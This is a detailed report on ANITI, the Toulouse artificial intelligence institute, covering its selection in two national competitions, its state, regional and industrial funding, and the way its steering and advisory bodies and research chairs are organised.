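# ANITI, the Toulouse artificial intelligence institute: funding, governance and leadership

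## What ANITI is and how the French state selected it

The Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) is a public-private research institute created in 2019 in Toulouse, in south-west France. Its researchers try to make artificial intelligence reliable enough for aircraft, trains, cars and factories, where engineers must be able to explain what a system does and show an authority that it is safe. Much of the work concerns hybrid AI. Université Côte d'Azur's *Premier bilan du réseau des 3IA* (2021), a joint press kit from four French AI institutes, describes hybrid AI as combining machine learning from data with explicit models that express constraints and allow logical reasoning. ANITI also trains students and working engineers, and it supports start-ups. In May 2024 it had 16 laboratories, seven universities and engineering schools, 35 industrial partners and 300 researchers,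 according to Université de Toulouse's *ANITI, pionnier dans l'IA de confiance, devient un cluster labellisé par l'État* (2024).

The French state has chosen ANITI twice, in 2019 and in 2024, each time through a national competition.

### The programmes behind the grants

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, proposed a network of "interdisciplinary institutes of artificial intelligence", or 3IA. His report on AI inspired the national strategy that President Emmanuel Macron announced on 29 March 2018. According to the Université Côte d'Azur press kit, Villani wanted the institutes to offer researchers prestigious places to work, train people at a high level and shorten the path from an academic idea to a product, so the plan involved companies from the start.

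The state funded the 3IA institutes through the third round (PIA3) of its investment programme, the Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA). A larger plan, France 2030, has since replaced the PIA. It has 54 billion euros for fields including health, energy and space, and it funds the AI Clusters, the label and grant that followed the 3IA programme. The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, an office under the prime minister, runs France 2030.

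The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the public agency that funds research projects in France, ran both competitions. It selects, finances and monitors France 2030 projects in higher education and research, according to the French government's press release *France 2030* (2023).

### The university that carries ANITI

The ANR pays the grant to one coordinating institution, which can pass shares of it on to the other partners. Under the rules of the first competition, set out in the ANR's *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018), only a public institution of higher education or research could be the coordinator. Companies could be partners but could not receive any of the grant.

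ANITI's coordinating institution is a federation of universities and schools in the Toulouse area. It is legally a *communauté d'universités et établissements* (COMUE), a public body whose founding institutions each keep their own legal personality and statutes. Its seven founders include the three older Toulouse universities and the aerospace school ISAE-Supaéro.

The federation has changed its name twice since ANITI began, and another body now has one of its old names.

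| Period | Name | Which body |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 2022 | Université fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées | The federation |
| December 2022 to October 2024 | Université de Toulouse | The federation |
| Since October 2024 | COMUE de Toulouse | The federation |
| Since 1 January 2025 | Université de Toulouse | The former Université Toulouse III |

The first change came with the research ministry's *Décret no 2022-1537 du 8 décembre 2022* (2022). The federation made the second change itself when its board voted for the new name by 29 votes to none on 18 October 2024, as recorded in Université de Toulouse's *Délibération du conseil d'administration n°2024/030* (2024). Most of the institutions on the site wanted to free the old name for a new university, according to board minutes of the Université de Toulouse (2024). That university replaced Toulouse III at the start of 2025, under the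 ministry's *Décret no 2024-1156 du 4 décembre 2024* (2024).

So the "Université de Toulouse" named as ANITI's coordinator in the papers of the second competition is the federation, not the university that has the name today. The confusion may not last, because the decree of 2024 provides for the new university to replace the federation gradually. In July 2025 the federation gave 2028 as the horizon for building a new institution on the site (Comue de Toulouse, *Toulouse lance le Cluster IA ANITI*, 2025). The federation still exists, and its academic senate met on 10 March 2026 (Comue de Toulouse, *Avis du sénat académique n° 2026/002*, 2026).

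### The first competition, 2018–2019

The ANR opened the call for 3IA institutes on 25 July 2018. The state wanted four or five institutes and set aside 100 million euros up to 2022. To receive funding, an institute had to bring its teams together on one site, so a network of distant laboratories did not qualify. It also had to build its research around chairs (funded positions whose holders were approved by an international jury) and at least double the number of students in AI.

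Applicants also had to meet a financial test, under which the state would cover at most a third of the budget and public partners and companies would each supply at least another third. Companies had to have committed a fifth by the time of the application, with a third as a realistic target after three years. The ANR's *Précisions sur l'appel à manifestations d'intérêt 3IA* (2018) added that local government money did not count towards these shares. The ANR asked only that governance be simple and effective, and left the design to the applicants.

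Selection had two stages. Sites first submitted a file of at most ten pages by 28 September 2018. The jury judged it on the coherence of the scientific strategy, the number of researchers of international standing and their publications, the range of AI topics, the partners' commitments and the fit between budget and plans. Only sites that passed could submit a full project. The jury was advisory at both stages. It gave its opinion to a steering committee of state representatives, which made a proposal to the prime minister.

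On 6 November 2018, Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse learned that they had advanced to the second phase of the selection. The ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* gives an A+ to ANITI, with Nicholas Asher as project leader, and to the Paris project PRAIRIE. The other two projects have an A. All four eventually received the label.

ANITI submitted its full project on 19 February 2019 and went before the jury on 11 April, according to its own *General Overview* slides. Aude Billard, a professor at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, chaired the jury. None of its 13 members, who included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Michael Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, came from a French institution.

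The government probably announced the result on 24 April 2019. Its press release, *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019), bears that date, and the national research organisation CNRS also gives it. ANITI's slides give 26 April without explanation, which may refer to some later formal step.

The label ran for an initial four years, with 75 million euros from PIA3 for the four institutes together. The government announced a review after two years, which could change the funding. The jury also recommended themes, which for Toulouse were transport, the environment and health. By the end of 2021, the institutes' joint press kit listed ANITI's themes as mobility, transport and the industry of the future. The environment returned as a new field in the 2024 plans.

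In that review, the jury gave an extremely favourable opinion and recommended larger budgets, according to a deputy's question in the Assemblée nationale (2023), the lower house of parliament. The deputy complained that nobody knew what would happen to the institutes after December 2023, and that universities and companies could not commit to new chairs without knowing. The four-year term was renewable, but the state held another competition instead of simply extending it.

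### The second competition, 2023–2024

The ANR published the call for AI Clusters on 15 June 2023. The government offered 500 million euros for five to ten sites. Its aims had shifted towards teaching, and it wanted twice as many highly qualified AI specialists and at least three French institutions among the world's top 50 universities in the field. The state would now pay up to half of a project's cost, under the ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides* (2023), and companies had to contribute at least a fifth.

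The four existing institutes went straight to the full application, while newcomers first had to have a letter of intent approved by a committee. According to the ANR's report on the competition, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster*, sixteen newcomers sent letters, eight reached the full stage and five won. All four existing institutes won. This does not prove that the committee favoured them, since they had already passed one selection and a review.

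Stuart Russell returned as co-chair of the evaluation committee, alongside Antoine Bordes, a vice-president at the defence company Helsing. Six of its 16 members, including Russell, had sat on the first jury. But it differed considerably from that jury in having nine members based in France, several of them at companies. One worked for Thales, which is among ANITI's industrial supporters. The ANR barred members with a conflict of interest from seeing the file and required them to leave the room during the discussion. The agency's report does not list which members were excluded from which projects.

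The ANR received ANITI's application, led by Serge Gratton, on 28 September 2023, along with those of the other three institutes. The co-chairs assigned each project to three rapporteurs, who wrote their preliminary reports independently. The whole committee discussed these reports on 23 October and then sent each applicant eight questions, four common to all projects and four specific to its own. At the hearing, each delegation had 30 minutes to present its project and answer the questions, followed by 45 minutes of discussion.

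The rapporteurs rated every project from A to C in nine areas:

- the consortium
- training
- research and innovation
- European and international standing
- dissemination
- ambition and strategy
- governance
- funding
- environmental impact

They also gave an overall grade, and in this round a B meant an interesting project with serious weaknesses. The ANR has not published the grades, so ANITI's grade cannot be compared with the A+ it received in 2018.

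After the hearings of 30 October, the committee immediately recommended two of the four institutes. It deferred its judgement on the other two and asked them for resized projects. It received these on 11 December, heard them on 19 December, and then recommended both institutes. The ANR does not name the two deferred institutes, so it is unclear whether ANITI was one of them.

Press reports of the results contain a few weak hints about the others. The table of winners in News Tank Éducation & Recherche's *IA Cluster* (2024) lists a plan to "resize and widen" its field of action among the Côte d'Azur institute's aims, but this could just as well describe an expansion. Grenoble asked for nearly 100 million euros and received 70, according to AEF info's *Clusters IA*, but the state later cut the money for everyone, which may also explain the gap.

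### The cut from 500 to 360 million euros

By the end of January 2024 the committee had heard all the applicants except two newcomers, which it had also asked to resize their projects. The state then cut the total national funding from 500 to 360 million euros and the length of the projects from seven years to five. Applicants had planned for seven years. As late as September 2023 the ANR, answering their questions in its *Appel à projets IA Cluster* (2023), told them to project their indicators seven years ahead.

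The programme lost its last two years, but its annual funding stayed almost the same, at about 71 million a year under the original plan (500 million over seven years) and 72 million under the reduced one (360 million over five). Grenoble's figures fit this pattern, since five sevenths of 100 million is about 71 million. Individual winners could still fare worse than the average, and the executive director of the Côte d'Azur institute told AEF info that it would have to rework its economic model.

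On 5 March 2024, the ANR launched an unforeseen extra round of evaluation because projects written for seven years now needed revision. Applicants had until 11 April to answer targeted requests from the state. For the two newcomers still under review, the agency merged this round with the resizing, and they had a second hearing before the scientific committee on 19 April.

The other seven projects, including ANITI, had no further hearing. A separate committee examined their revised files on 23 April and approved them all. Most of its members were state officials, representing the investment office, the research and digital ministries and the national AI coordination. The chairs of the scientific committee also sat on it. This committee approved the five-year version of ANITI that the state went on to fund, whereas the outside scientists had judged a seven-year project.

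Macron announced the nine winners on 21 May 2024. The government's press release *France 2030* (2024) lists awards ranging from 75 million euros for the Paris institute to 20 million each for four projects, including ANITI. The prime minister issued the formal decision on 4 November 2024. ANITI publicly launched its cluster on 7 July 2025, over two years after the call.

Some descriptions of ANITI still mention a renewable four-year term. On the institute's slides, this phrase refers to the 3IA label of 2019, and the trade publication ActuIA likewise ties it to the PIA. Five years is the better figure for the current grant. The ANR gives this figure for the programme, and Research Professional News' *French AI clusters up and running with 360m to play with* (2024) and another winner's announcement, ENSAE's *Consortium led by IP Paris and HEC Paris wins a €70million call* (2024), agree with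 it. Each project's exact length and starting date depend on its grant contract with the ANR, so the May 2024 announcement is not enough to determine when ANITI's funding ends.

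## Who pays for ANITI and how large its budget is

ANITI's main contributors are the state, the Occitanie Region, the local authority Toulouse Métropole, academic partners and companies. In *Artificial And Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute*, Gratton and Redon (2024), its scientific director and director of operations, forecast a budget of 90 million euros: 20 million from the ANR, 10 million from regional government, 20 million from academic partners, 30 million from companies and 10 million from other sources.

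ANITI cannot simply spend this total, because partners may contribute in kind (staff time, premises or equipment counted at a money value) as well as in cash. ANITI's published budgets do not separate the two. Gratton and Redon also marked the regional and industrial amounts as targets, whereas the state's 20 million was an award.

### The published totals

The 2019 brochure *Artificial & Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute*, from Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées, gives a target of 100 million euros over four years from universities, companies, public authorities and the PIA3 programme. When ANITI won the AI Cluster label in May 2024, the Université de Toulouse's press release gave a budget of 70 million euros. A forecast of 90 million followed six months later, and ANITI's home page still gave that figure in November 2026.

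| Millions of euros | Brochure, 2019 | Press release, May 2024 | Slides, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Status | Target | Not stated | Forecast |
| Period | Four years | Not stated | Not stated |
| State | Not given | Not given | 20 |
| Occitanie Region | 24 | Not given | 10 (target) |
| Toulouse Métropole | 4 | Not given | Not listed |
| Academic partners | Not given | Not given | 20 |
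| Companies | Not given | Not given | 30 (target) |
| Other | Not given | Not given | 10 |

The 90 million probably covers the period of the AI Cluster grant, since it includes that grant's 20 million. Over five years, it would come to 18 million a year, compared with 25 million in the 2019 plan.

The 70 million could refer to the first period or the second, because the press release lists it next to the founding date of 2019, the 19 new chairs and the institute's past publications.

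### How much of the 90 million depends on targets

The state pays 22% of the 90 million euro plan, and other sources contribute 3.5 euros for each euro from the state. The regional and industrial targets together make up 40 million euros, or 44% of the total, so the plan would change considerably if they fell short.

| Part of the 40 million that arrives | Total budget | State share | Other euros per state euro |
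|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 million | 22% | 3.5 |
| Half | 70 million | 29% | 2.5 |
| None | 50 million | 40% | 1.5 |

The middle case gives the same total as the press release of May 2024, but this may be a coincidence.

A ratio of 3.5 is high compared with that of ENACT, another winning cluster, based in Lorraine and Strasbourg. ENACT planned a budget of about 67 million euros over five years, including 30 million from the state, according to AEF info. That is about 1.2 euros from other sources for each euro from the state.

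Finished projects in ANITI's region brought in even less co-funding. The 29 research and training projects in Occitanie that had ended by the end of 2022 received 272.6 million euros from the state's investment programmes and 99.6 million in co-funding, or 37 cents per state euro, according to the ANR's *Synthèse du suivi du Plan France 2030*. However, the ANR's count excludes the partner institutions' own contributions. Without the 20 million from academic partners, ANITI's planned ratio would fall from 3.5 to 2.5. The comparison is also rough because many of the finished projects were of a different kind, such as "laboratories of excellence" in other sciences.

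### The state grants

The size of ANITI's first state grant is uncertain. The ANR's *Artificial intelligence, a priority development*, part of its 2019 annual report, lists a total of 74.5 million euros for the four 3IA institutes. An equal split would have given each about 18.6 million euros.

The Côte d'Azur institute received 19 million for that period, according to AEF info. The ANR granted it 3 million more in the summer of 2022, the deputy Philippe Pradal told the Assemblée nationale in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, and the 19 million may include this increase. A first grant of 18 or 19 million to ANITI would fit these figures, but Toulouse, Grenoble and Paris may have received unequal amounts.

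The ANR and the institutes signed their funding agreements only in the summer of 2020, and the institutes did not really get going until 2021, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes. The court also found that the state gave the four institutes bridge funding while they waited for the AI Cluster grants, but it did not publish the amounts.

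ANITI's second grant was 20 million euros, one of the four smallest awarded to the nine clusters. The French government's *L'IA comme un accélérateur et un différentiateur d'innovation* (2024) lists the awards as follows.

| Cluster | Coordinating institution | Award (millions of euros) | 3IA institute from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | Université Paris Sciences et Lettres | 75 | Yes |
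| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | 70 | Yes |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | 70 | No |
| PostGenAI@PARIS | Sorbonne Université | 35 | No |
| ENACT | Université de Lorraine | 30 | No |
| ANITI IA Cluster | Université de Toulouse (the federation) | 20 | Yes |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | 20 | Yes |
| DATAIA-Cluster | Université Paris-Saclay | 20 | No |
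| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | 20 | No |

ANITI receives 5.6% of the 360 million. Two of the older institutes, Paris and Grenoble, won more than three times as much, so past membership of the 3IA network did not guarantee a large award. ANITI's smaller award does not prove that the evaluators thought less of it, since applicants could ask for very different amounts.

According to the Cour des comptes, any France 2030 decision above 15 million euros needs approval from both the plan's executive committee and the prime minister, which takes several months. This probably explains part of the wait between the president's announcement in May 2024 and the formal decision in November.

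By 30 June 2025 the state had committed all 360 million euros but had paid the nine clusters only 61.2 million, or 17%. The Cour des comptes does not break this sum down by cluster. The total is close to one year's instalment, since the ANR pays up to 90% of a grant in annual advances, which would average 18% a year over five years. For ANITI, an advance of 18% would be 3.6 million euros, though the actual schedule depends on its contract.

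The ANR's regional summary also does not show how much ANITI received from the first grant. It gives only the total paid to all 96 state-funded projects in Occitanie by the end of 2022, which was 781.2 million euros.

### What the grant can pay for

The ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides des projets financés* (2023) sets the conditions for the AI Cluster grants. The state pays half of the project's cost, excluding the general overheads of hosting it, and the coordinating university has to find the other half. Companies must contribute a fifth, and the university can also count its own money, staff time and contributions from other public bodies towards its half.

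Within those limits the grant covers eligible costs in full. ANITI can use it to:

- hire people on contracts for the project
- buy and maintain equipment
- fund student grants and researchers' travel
- pay for patents and outside services
- replace lecturers who teach less because of the project, up to 50,000 euros a year
- cover administrative overheads, up to 20% of the other eligible spending

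The grant cannot pay the basic salaries of permanent civil servants, who in France include most university researchers. As in the first competition, companies cannot receive any of it. The university must send the ANR a consortium agreement within 12 months of signing the grant contract, which the ANR uses to check that the public partners are not subsidising companies indirectly.

The ANR pays the first advance within 30 days of signing the contract. To receive the final 10%, the university must submit a full statement of spending and reports that the ANR's reviewers find satisfactory. The ANR then adjusts the final payment to match what the partners spent and recovers any overpayment, so the 20 million awarded to ANITI is a maximum.

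Each partner's accounting officer or auditor must certify its spending. The coordinator can move money between equipment, staff and running costs without permission as long as the change stays within 30% of the grant. It must send regular progress reports, and a final report within two months of the project's end. The ANR can inspect the partners' accounts and premises for up to two years after the request for the final payment. If the project falls seriously behind, the state can suspend the grant or demand money back.

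### The Region and Toulouse Métropole

The Occitanie Region's planned contribution fell by more than half, from 24 million euros in 2019 to 10 million in 2024. Its share of the total budget also fell, from 24% to 11%, so the smaller overall budget does not explain the drop. If the new plan runs for five years, the yearly amount falls from 6 million euros to 2 million.

ANITI's published budgets contain no explanation for this. The 24 million was part of a target, and the Region may never have paid all of it. According to AEF info, the Region announced a wider AI plan for 2024–2028 at the time of the cluster awards, so it may also have moved some of its support to other AI projects. The state's rules now let local government contributions count towards the half that the state does not pay, so regional funding fell just as it became more useful to ANITI.

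Some of the Region's money is earmarked for the AI for Health programme, which ANITI runs. In October 2026, ANITI opened the programme's fourth call for projects to fund research internships for second-year master's students. It is unclear from the announcement how much the programme costs or whether it counts towards the 10 million.

The 2019 brochure and ANITI's current presentation page both list a contribution of 4 million euros from Toulouse Métropole. The current figure could be a second contribution of the same size or the original one carried over. The November 2024 forecast does not list the Métropole separately, so its money may be among the 10 million euros from other sources.

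The 2019 brochure also mentions up to 1 million euros a year in early funding for start-ups from Toulouse Tech Transfer, a company that helps turn public research into products. The brochure does not make clear whether this money was part of the 100 million.

### Academic partners

The academic partners probably contribute most of their 20 million euros as staff time. Universities and research bodies already pay their permanent researchers, and the ANR lets them count this work as co-funding, even though its own grant cannot be used for those salaries.

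The size of the sum fits this explanation. Gratton and Redon count 120 researchers in ANITI's team, so 20 million euros over five years would come to about 33,000 euros per researcher a year. That is well below the full cost of employing one, as we would expect if they gave ANITI only part of their time. This contribution is valuable, but ANITI cannot use it to pay for a new laboratory or another doctoral student.

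### Companies

Companies are meant to supply 30 million euros, a third of the budget and more than the state. They contribute in several ways. In November 2024, ANITI had 50 engineers on secondment from companies, according to Gratton and Redon. ANITI also listed 25 doctoral students under CIFRE, a national scheme in which a company employs the student and a public laboratory supervises the research. It had industrial chairs on subjects including certification, energy networks and remote sensing.

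Seconded engineers alone could bring ANITI close to its industrial target, even if it received little cash. Assuming an engineer costs an employer 100,000 euros a year, 50 full-time engineers would be worth 25 million euros over five years. Part-time secondments would be worth less.

The ANR has to accept these contributions before they count. Pradal told the Assemblée nationale in 2023 that, for this reason, the budgets of all the 3IA institutes were forecasts. A third of the money depended on companies, and the amount the ANR accepted could vary greatly from year to year.

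The Côte d'Azur institute came close to its goal of a one-third share from companies. It valued its work with companies in 2019–2023 at nearly 16 million euros, or 31% of its planned budget of 51.5 million. The goal was therefore realistic for at least one institute in the network. ANITI's budgets contain only targets for company money, so the same comparison is not possible for Toulouse.

### The DEEL programme

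ANITI's best-known work with industry is DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a programme to develop AI that manufacturers can install in aircraft, spacecraft and land vehicles. IRT Saint Exupéry, a separate technological research institute in Toulouse, runs it with partners in Quebec. Its planned budget was 30 million euros over five years, according to Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées' *Séduits par le projet Aniti, les industriels s'engagent* (2019). Participating companies included Airbus, Thales, Continental and Renault.

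The university federation and IRT Saint Exupéry signed a partnership agreement on 10 February 2019 and announced it on 18 February, the day before ANITI submitted its full application for the 3IA label. The agreement helped ANITI show industry support for the project at a time when companies had to have committed at least a fifth of the budget. The announcement does not say whether ANITI counted any DEEL money towards that fifth.

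It is unclear whether ANITI's budget includes DEEL. Gratton and Redon list DEEL among ANITI's integrative programmes, so it is part of the research plan, and some of the engineers or company contributions in ANITI's figures may come from it. But the 30 million is the total for DEEL, which another institute runs and which includes Canadian partners. The state also funds technological research institutes through separate grants, so that total may include public as well as company money.

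For these reasons, the 30 million for DEEL should not be added to ANITI's 90 million. It is also different from the 30 million that ANITI hopes to receive from companies under the 2024 plan.

### What the Cour des comptes found

The Cour des comptes has examined the national AI strategy twice. Its first report, published on 6 April 2023, covered research and higher education, according to *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre. The report's main criticism of the 3IA institutes' funding was that four years was too short to attract lasting support from others. Comparable German centres had longer-term funding.

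The government addressed part of this concern within a month, though it was responding to Pradal rather than to the auditors. Sarah El Haïry, a junior minister, promised that funding for all four institutes would continue without a break at the end of 2023. The government later kept that promise through the bridge funding.

In its second report, from November 2025, the Cour des comptes noted that the new grants last five years and considered its recommendation on multi-year funding fulfilled. But it said that the cuts made during the competition had reduced the projects' ambitions. It put the funding loss at 20%, although the fall from 500 to 360 million euros is 28%.

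The auditors were more positive about private co-funding, which they said had exceeded expectations. They based this on the clusters' financial plans, not money received. ANITI is the exception at 20%, the lowest share of the nine clusters and exactly the required minimum. Six of the others have between 33% and 48%. The report names Airbus, Alstom, the electricity grid operator RTE and Renault as ANITI's private funders.

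The report does not explain what these percentages are shares of, and the figures for two clusters, 220% and 222%, cannot be shares of a total budget. ANITI's 20% is most likely a share of the project's total cost. A state grant of 20 million euros requires a project costing at least 40 million, of which companies must pay at least 8 million, and 20% of the grant alone would be only 4 million.

Twenty percent of a 90 million euro budget would be 18 million euros, 12 million less than ANITI's own industrial target. ANITI may have promised the ANR a cautious amount and set itself a higher goal, or the two figures may be based on different total costs.

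The auditors' other main concern was that the grants mostly pay for temporary staff, whose jobs may disappear when the money ends. This is largely because the ANR's rules bar it from funding permanent civil servants' salaries. The state planned a separate 40 million euro scheme for research chairs at the clusters, on condition that universities created permanent posts. By June 2025 it had committed none of that money and had postponed the scheme to the next phase of the national strategy.

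## Who takes the decisions at ANITI

ANITI's steering committee decides its strategy, but the federation of Toulouse universities holds the state grant, employs the support staff and handles the contracts.

### What the coordinating university controls

ANITI almost certainly has no legal personality, which an organisation needs to hire people, own property or sign contracts in its own name. The federation recruits ANITI's support staff as its own contract employees. Comue de Toulouse's *Chargé·e des affaires juridiques ANITI* (2025), a job notice for a lawyer, describes ANITI as an institute that the federation hosts. The lawyer drafts ANITI's research agreements and reports to the institute's general secretary, Corinne Joffre, but must follow the procedure of the federation's legal department until the parties have signed. The federation's finance department checks any agreement that affects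 its budget.

The federation's board also approves the prices of ANITI's training. On 17 October 2025 it voted 21 to none for a rate of 350 euros an hour per speaker, with a 50% discount for ANITI's partners, public institutions and associations, as recorded in Comue de Toulouse's *Délibération du conseil d’administration n°2025/044* (2025). ANITI's staff wrote the proposal, and their note to the board lists ANITI as the "service" that submitted it, as if it were a department of the federation.

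The board has also voted on larger sums. At the same meeting, board member Patrick Piera recalled that it had once voted two million in bonuses for ANITI, according to the minutes in Comue de Toulouse's *Délibération du conseil d’administration n°2025/045* (2025). The minutes do not include the date of that vote or the intended recipients, so it is unclear how much ANITI paid out.

The federation will probably close before ANITI's grant ends. Comue de Toulouse's *Délibération du conseil d’administration n°2026-001* (2026) records that the federation's board voted by 19 to 2 on 9 March 2026 for a target closing date of 31 December 2027. Its tasks and staff are due to move to the new Université de Toulouse the day after that date, according to the minutes in Comue de Toulouse's *Délibération du conseil d’administration n°2026-013* (2026). If ANITI's five-year grant began around the time of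 the prime minister's decision in November 2024, it would run until late 2029, and the new university would have to take over as coordinator for the last two years.

Some control could pass to the new university sooner. Comue de Toulouse's *Délibération du conseil d’administration n°2026-003* (2026) keeps the federation as the employer until it closes, but lets managers at the new university direct the daily work of staff hosted there. In March 2026 this applied only to the doctoral school. Three months later, another notice for an ANITI lawyer, Comue de Toulouse's *Chargé·e des affaires juridiques et suivi de projets de recherche* (2026), mentioned the legal department "of the UT". The new university may have started to handle ANITI's contracts, or the initials may be left over from the federation's years as the Université de Toulouse.

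### The steering committee

Within ANITI, the steering committee makes the decisions. It meets six times a year under Olivier Simonin, a scientist ANITI lists under the federation. It has the power to approve the institute's strategy and its scientific, technological and educational roadmaps. It acts on proposals from the management, the outside scientific advisers and the education council.

Under the stated rule, four representatives of the academic partners sit on the steering committee with four from industry. But in July 2026, ANITI's published list, *Members of the Steering Committee*, had 19 names: Simonin, five "academic" members and 13 "industrial" ones. The "industrial" group included the president of the engineering school Toulouse INP, a vice-president of the former Toulouse III university and ANITI's two directors.

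This may be a fault in the page, such as a missing heading. The academic group also includes a regional politician, and Toulouse III had stopped using that name 18 months earlier. The membership is clearer when sorted by employer.

| Type of organisation | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research | Michael Toplis (the federation), Dominique Poquillon (Toulouse INP), Nicolas Destainville (Toulouse III), Jocelyn Méré (CNRS), Mohamed Kaâniche (LAAS-CNRS, a robotics and computing laboratory), Béatrice Laurent-Bonneau (IMT, the mathematics institute), Christophe Baehr (Météo-France) | 7 |
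| Companies | Jayant Sen Gupta (Airbus), Frédéric Barbaresco (Thales), Sébastien Soulages (Schaeffler), Michel-Marie Maudet (Linagora), Patrick Séguéla (Synapse and the digital business cluster D113) | 5 |
| Space agency and applied research centres | Vincent Martin (CNES), Loïc Courtot (IRT Saint Exupéry), Catherine Lambert (CERFACS) | 3 |
| ANITI's management | Serge Gratton, Romaric Redon | 2 |
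| Regional government | Nadia Pellefigue (Occitanie Region) | 1 |
| Chair | Olivier Simonin | 1 |

Companies have five of the 19 places. If the space agency and the two applied research centres count as industry, industry has eight members, and universities and public research have seven. The committee may therefore have kept the two sides roughly equal while growing to twice the size given in the rule.

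ANITI's description of the committee does not include voting rights, so it is unclear from the list alone who controls the committee. Most of the people listed are observers if only eight members vote, but if all 19 do, Gratton and Redon vote on proposals from their own management.

The Region has a seat through Pellefigue, its vice-president for higher education and research. Toulouse Métropole and the state have none, and the state relies instead on the conditions of its grant. The federation has only one seat, but its position is stronger than that seat alone would give it, because Toplis is its president and both Méré and Pellefigue sit on its board.

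Companies can change their representative. ANITI listed Isabelle Terrasse for Airbus in January 2026, and Sen Gupta had replaced her by July. ANITI's published rules do not limit how long a company can keep its place.

At MIAI, the Grenoble institute, academic institutions are permanent members of the steering committee, but the industrial seats rotate every two years, according to MIAI (2023). All six companies on MIAI's list in July 2024, including STMicroelectronics, Schneider Electric and Naver, were still there in September 2025, though that period is too short to show whether MIAI applies the rule. Rotation would at least give other companies a turn, whereas at ANITI a large employer such as Airbus could keep its place for as long as the institute exists.

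### The scientific advisory board

ANITI's scientific advisory board consists of six outside scientists with an international reputation in AI. They meet once a year to assess the institute's work, compare its research with international standards and check whether it has met its main objectives. They can recommend a change of strategy, but the steering committee decides whether to follow their advice.

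The steering committee appoints the six advisers on the recommendation of the scientific director. Gratton therefore proposes the people who assess the research he directs, and he is listed as a member of the committee that appoints them. The advisers work elsewhere, and scientists with established reputations have little reason to flatter the institute. But a director could avoid proposing known critics, and the board meets only once a year, so it depends heavily on what the management chooses to show it.

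The ANR's reviewers provide a more independent check. Their judgements also affect the money, whereas the advisory board has no power over the budget.

### Management, teaching and innovation

Several other bodies run the institute between meetings of the steering committee or advise it on particular subjects.

| Body | Members | Meetings | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational committee | The two directors and the heads of research, education and economic development | Weekly | Runs the institute from day to day |
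| Scientific committee | Management and the leaders of the integrative programmes | Weekly; quarterly with the directors of the main laboratories | Approves recruitment and coordinates research |
| Programme committees | Scientific and industrial leaders of each integrative programme, with the chairs and companies involved | Quarterly | Set the programme's direction and review its progress |
| Education Committee | Staff of the partner universities and schools | At least three times a year | Allocates teaching money, awards scholarships and labels courses |
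| Innovation business committee | ANITI's management, Toulouse Tech Transfer, the Region, Toulouse Métropole, local digital organisations and possible funders | Not stated | Assesses the economic development strategy |
| Partners' council | All academic, industrial and public partners | At least once a year | Follows progress and makes proposals |

The scientific committee is easily confused with the advisory board because of its name, but the two are quite different. The committee consists mainly of insiders, and its power over recruitment matters because the state grant pays mostly for temporary staff.

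Companies probably influence research most directly in the programme committees, where they and the scientists who will do the work agree on shared problems. ANITI planned eight integrative programmes. In November 2024 Gratton and Redon presented three, on certifiable AI for embedded systems, trustworthy AI for critical processes, and simulation, and listed the other five as still to come.

Companies' say over teaching is less clear. ANITI's description of its governance includes an education council, split equally between universities and industry, that supervises training and advises the steering committee. Elsewhere, ANITI calls the Education Committee the "sole governing body" for all its training. Hélène Tap, a professor at Toulouse INP, chairs this committee, which reports to the steering committee once a year. The Education Committee officially has 15 members, but ANITI names 17, all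 from universities and schools. If it has replaced the education council, companies have lost their half of the seats and now contribute through advisory boards and teaching.

Gratton also represents Toulouse INP on the Education Committee, so he takes part in teaching decisions as well as the weekly management of research.

### How ANITI chose its current chairs

The choice of the current research chairs involved companies, outside experts and the state. ANITI presented its call for proposals at an online meeting on 10 February 2023, four months before the state published its own call for AI Clusters. Researchers could apply for five types of chair, each lasting four years from 2024:

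- starting and advanced chairs, for individual researchers
- synergy chairs, for up to four lead researchers from different fields
- industrial chairs, which companies help to design and fund
- international chairs, to bring established researchers to Toulouse

On 10 March, ANITI held a morning of meetings between candidates and its industrial partners. Proposals were due on 5 May, so companies could influence them for nearly two months before any expert reviewed them.

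An international jury of 14 experts then selected the proposals, according to Gratton and Redon. Two experts reviewed each proposal in May 2023, and the jury compared and ranked the proposals in July before making the final selection in April 2024.

The successful candidates of summer 2023 did not yet have funding from the AI Cluster programme. One of them explained in *Our chair on large random tensors was selected for ANITI 2.0!*, on the website of the Toulouse computer science laboratory IRIT, that the chair would form part of ANITI's application to the state. The jury made its final selection in the same month that the state approved ANITI's revised five-year plan, so the jury may have had to fit the list of chairs to a smaller grant. It is unclear whether any chairs dropped out at that point, or whether the steering committee voted on the list.

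ANITI (2023) counted 57 applications after the deadline. Comparing these with the chairs that ANITI later announced shows a large difference between the types.

| Type of chair | Applications | Chairs awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting and advanced | 34 | 8 | 24% |
| Synergy | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| International | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Industrial | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Total | 57 | 19 | 33% |

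ANITI's later account gives slightly different totals of 51 proposals and 18 chairs, although its breakdown of the chairs adds up to 19. A difference of six proposals would not explain why industrial chairs did so well.

One likely reason is that each of these proposals needed a company willing to put substantial money into it, so the jury may have received better prepared projects. But ANITI also had to meet the state's minimum for company funding, and rejecting industrial chairs would have made that harder. We can't tell from the success rates how much weight the jury gave to the money.

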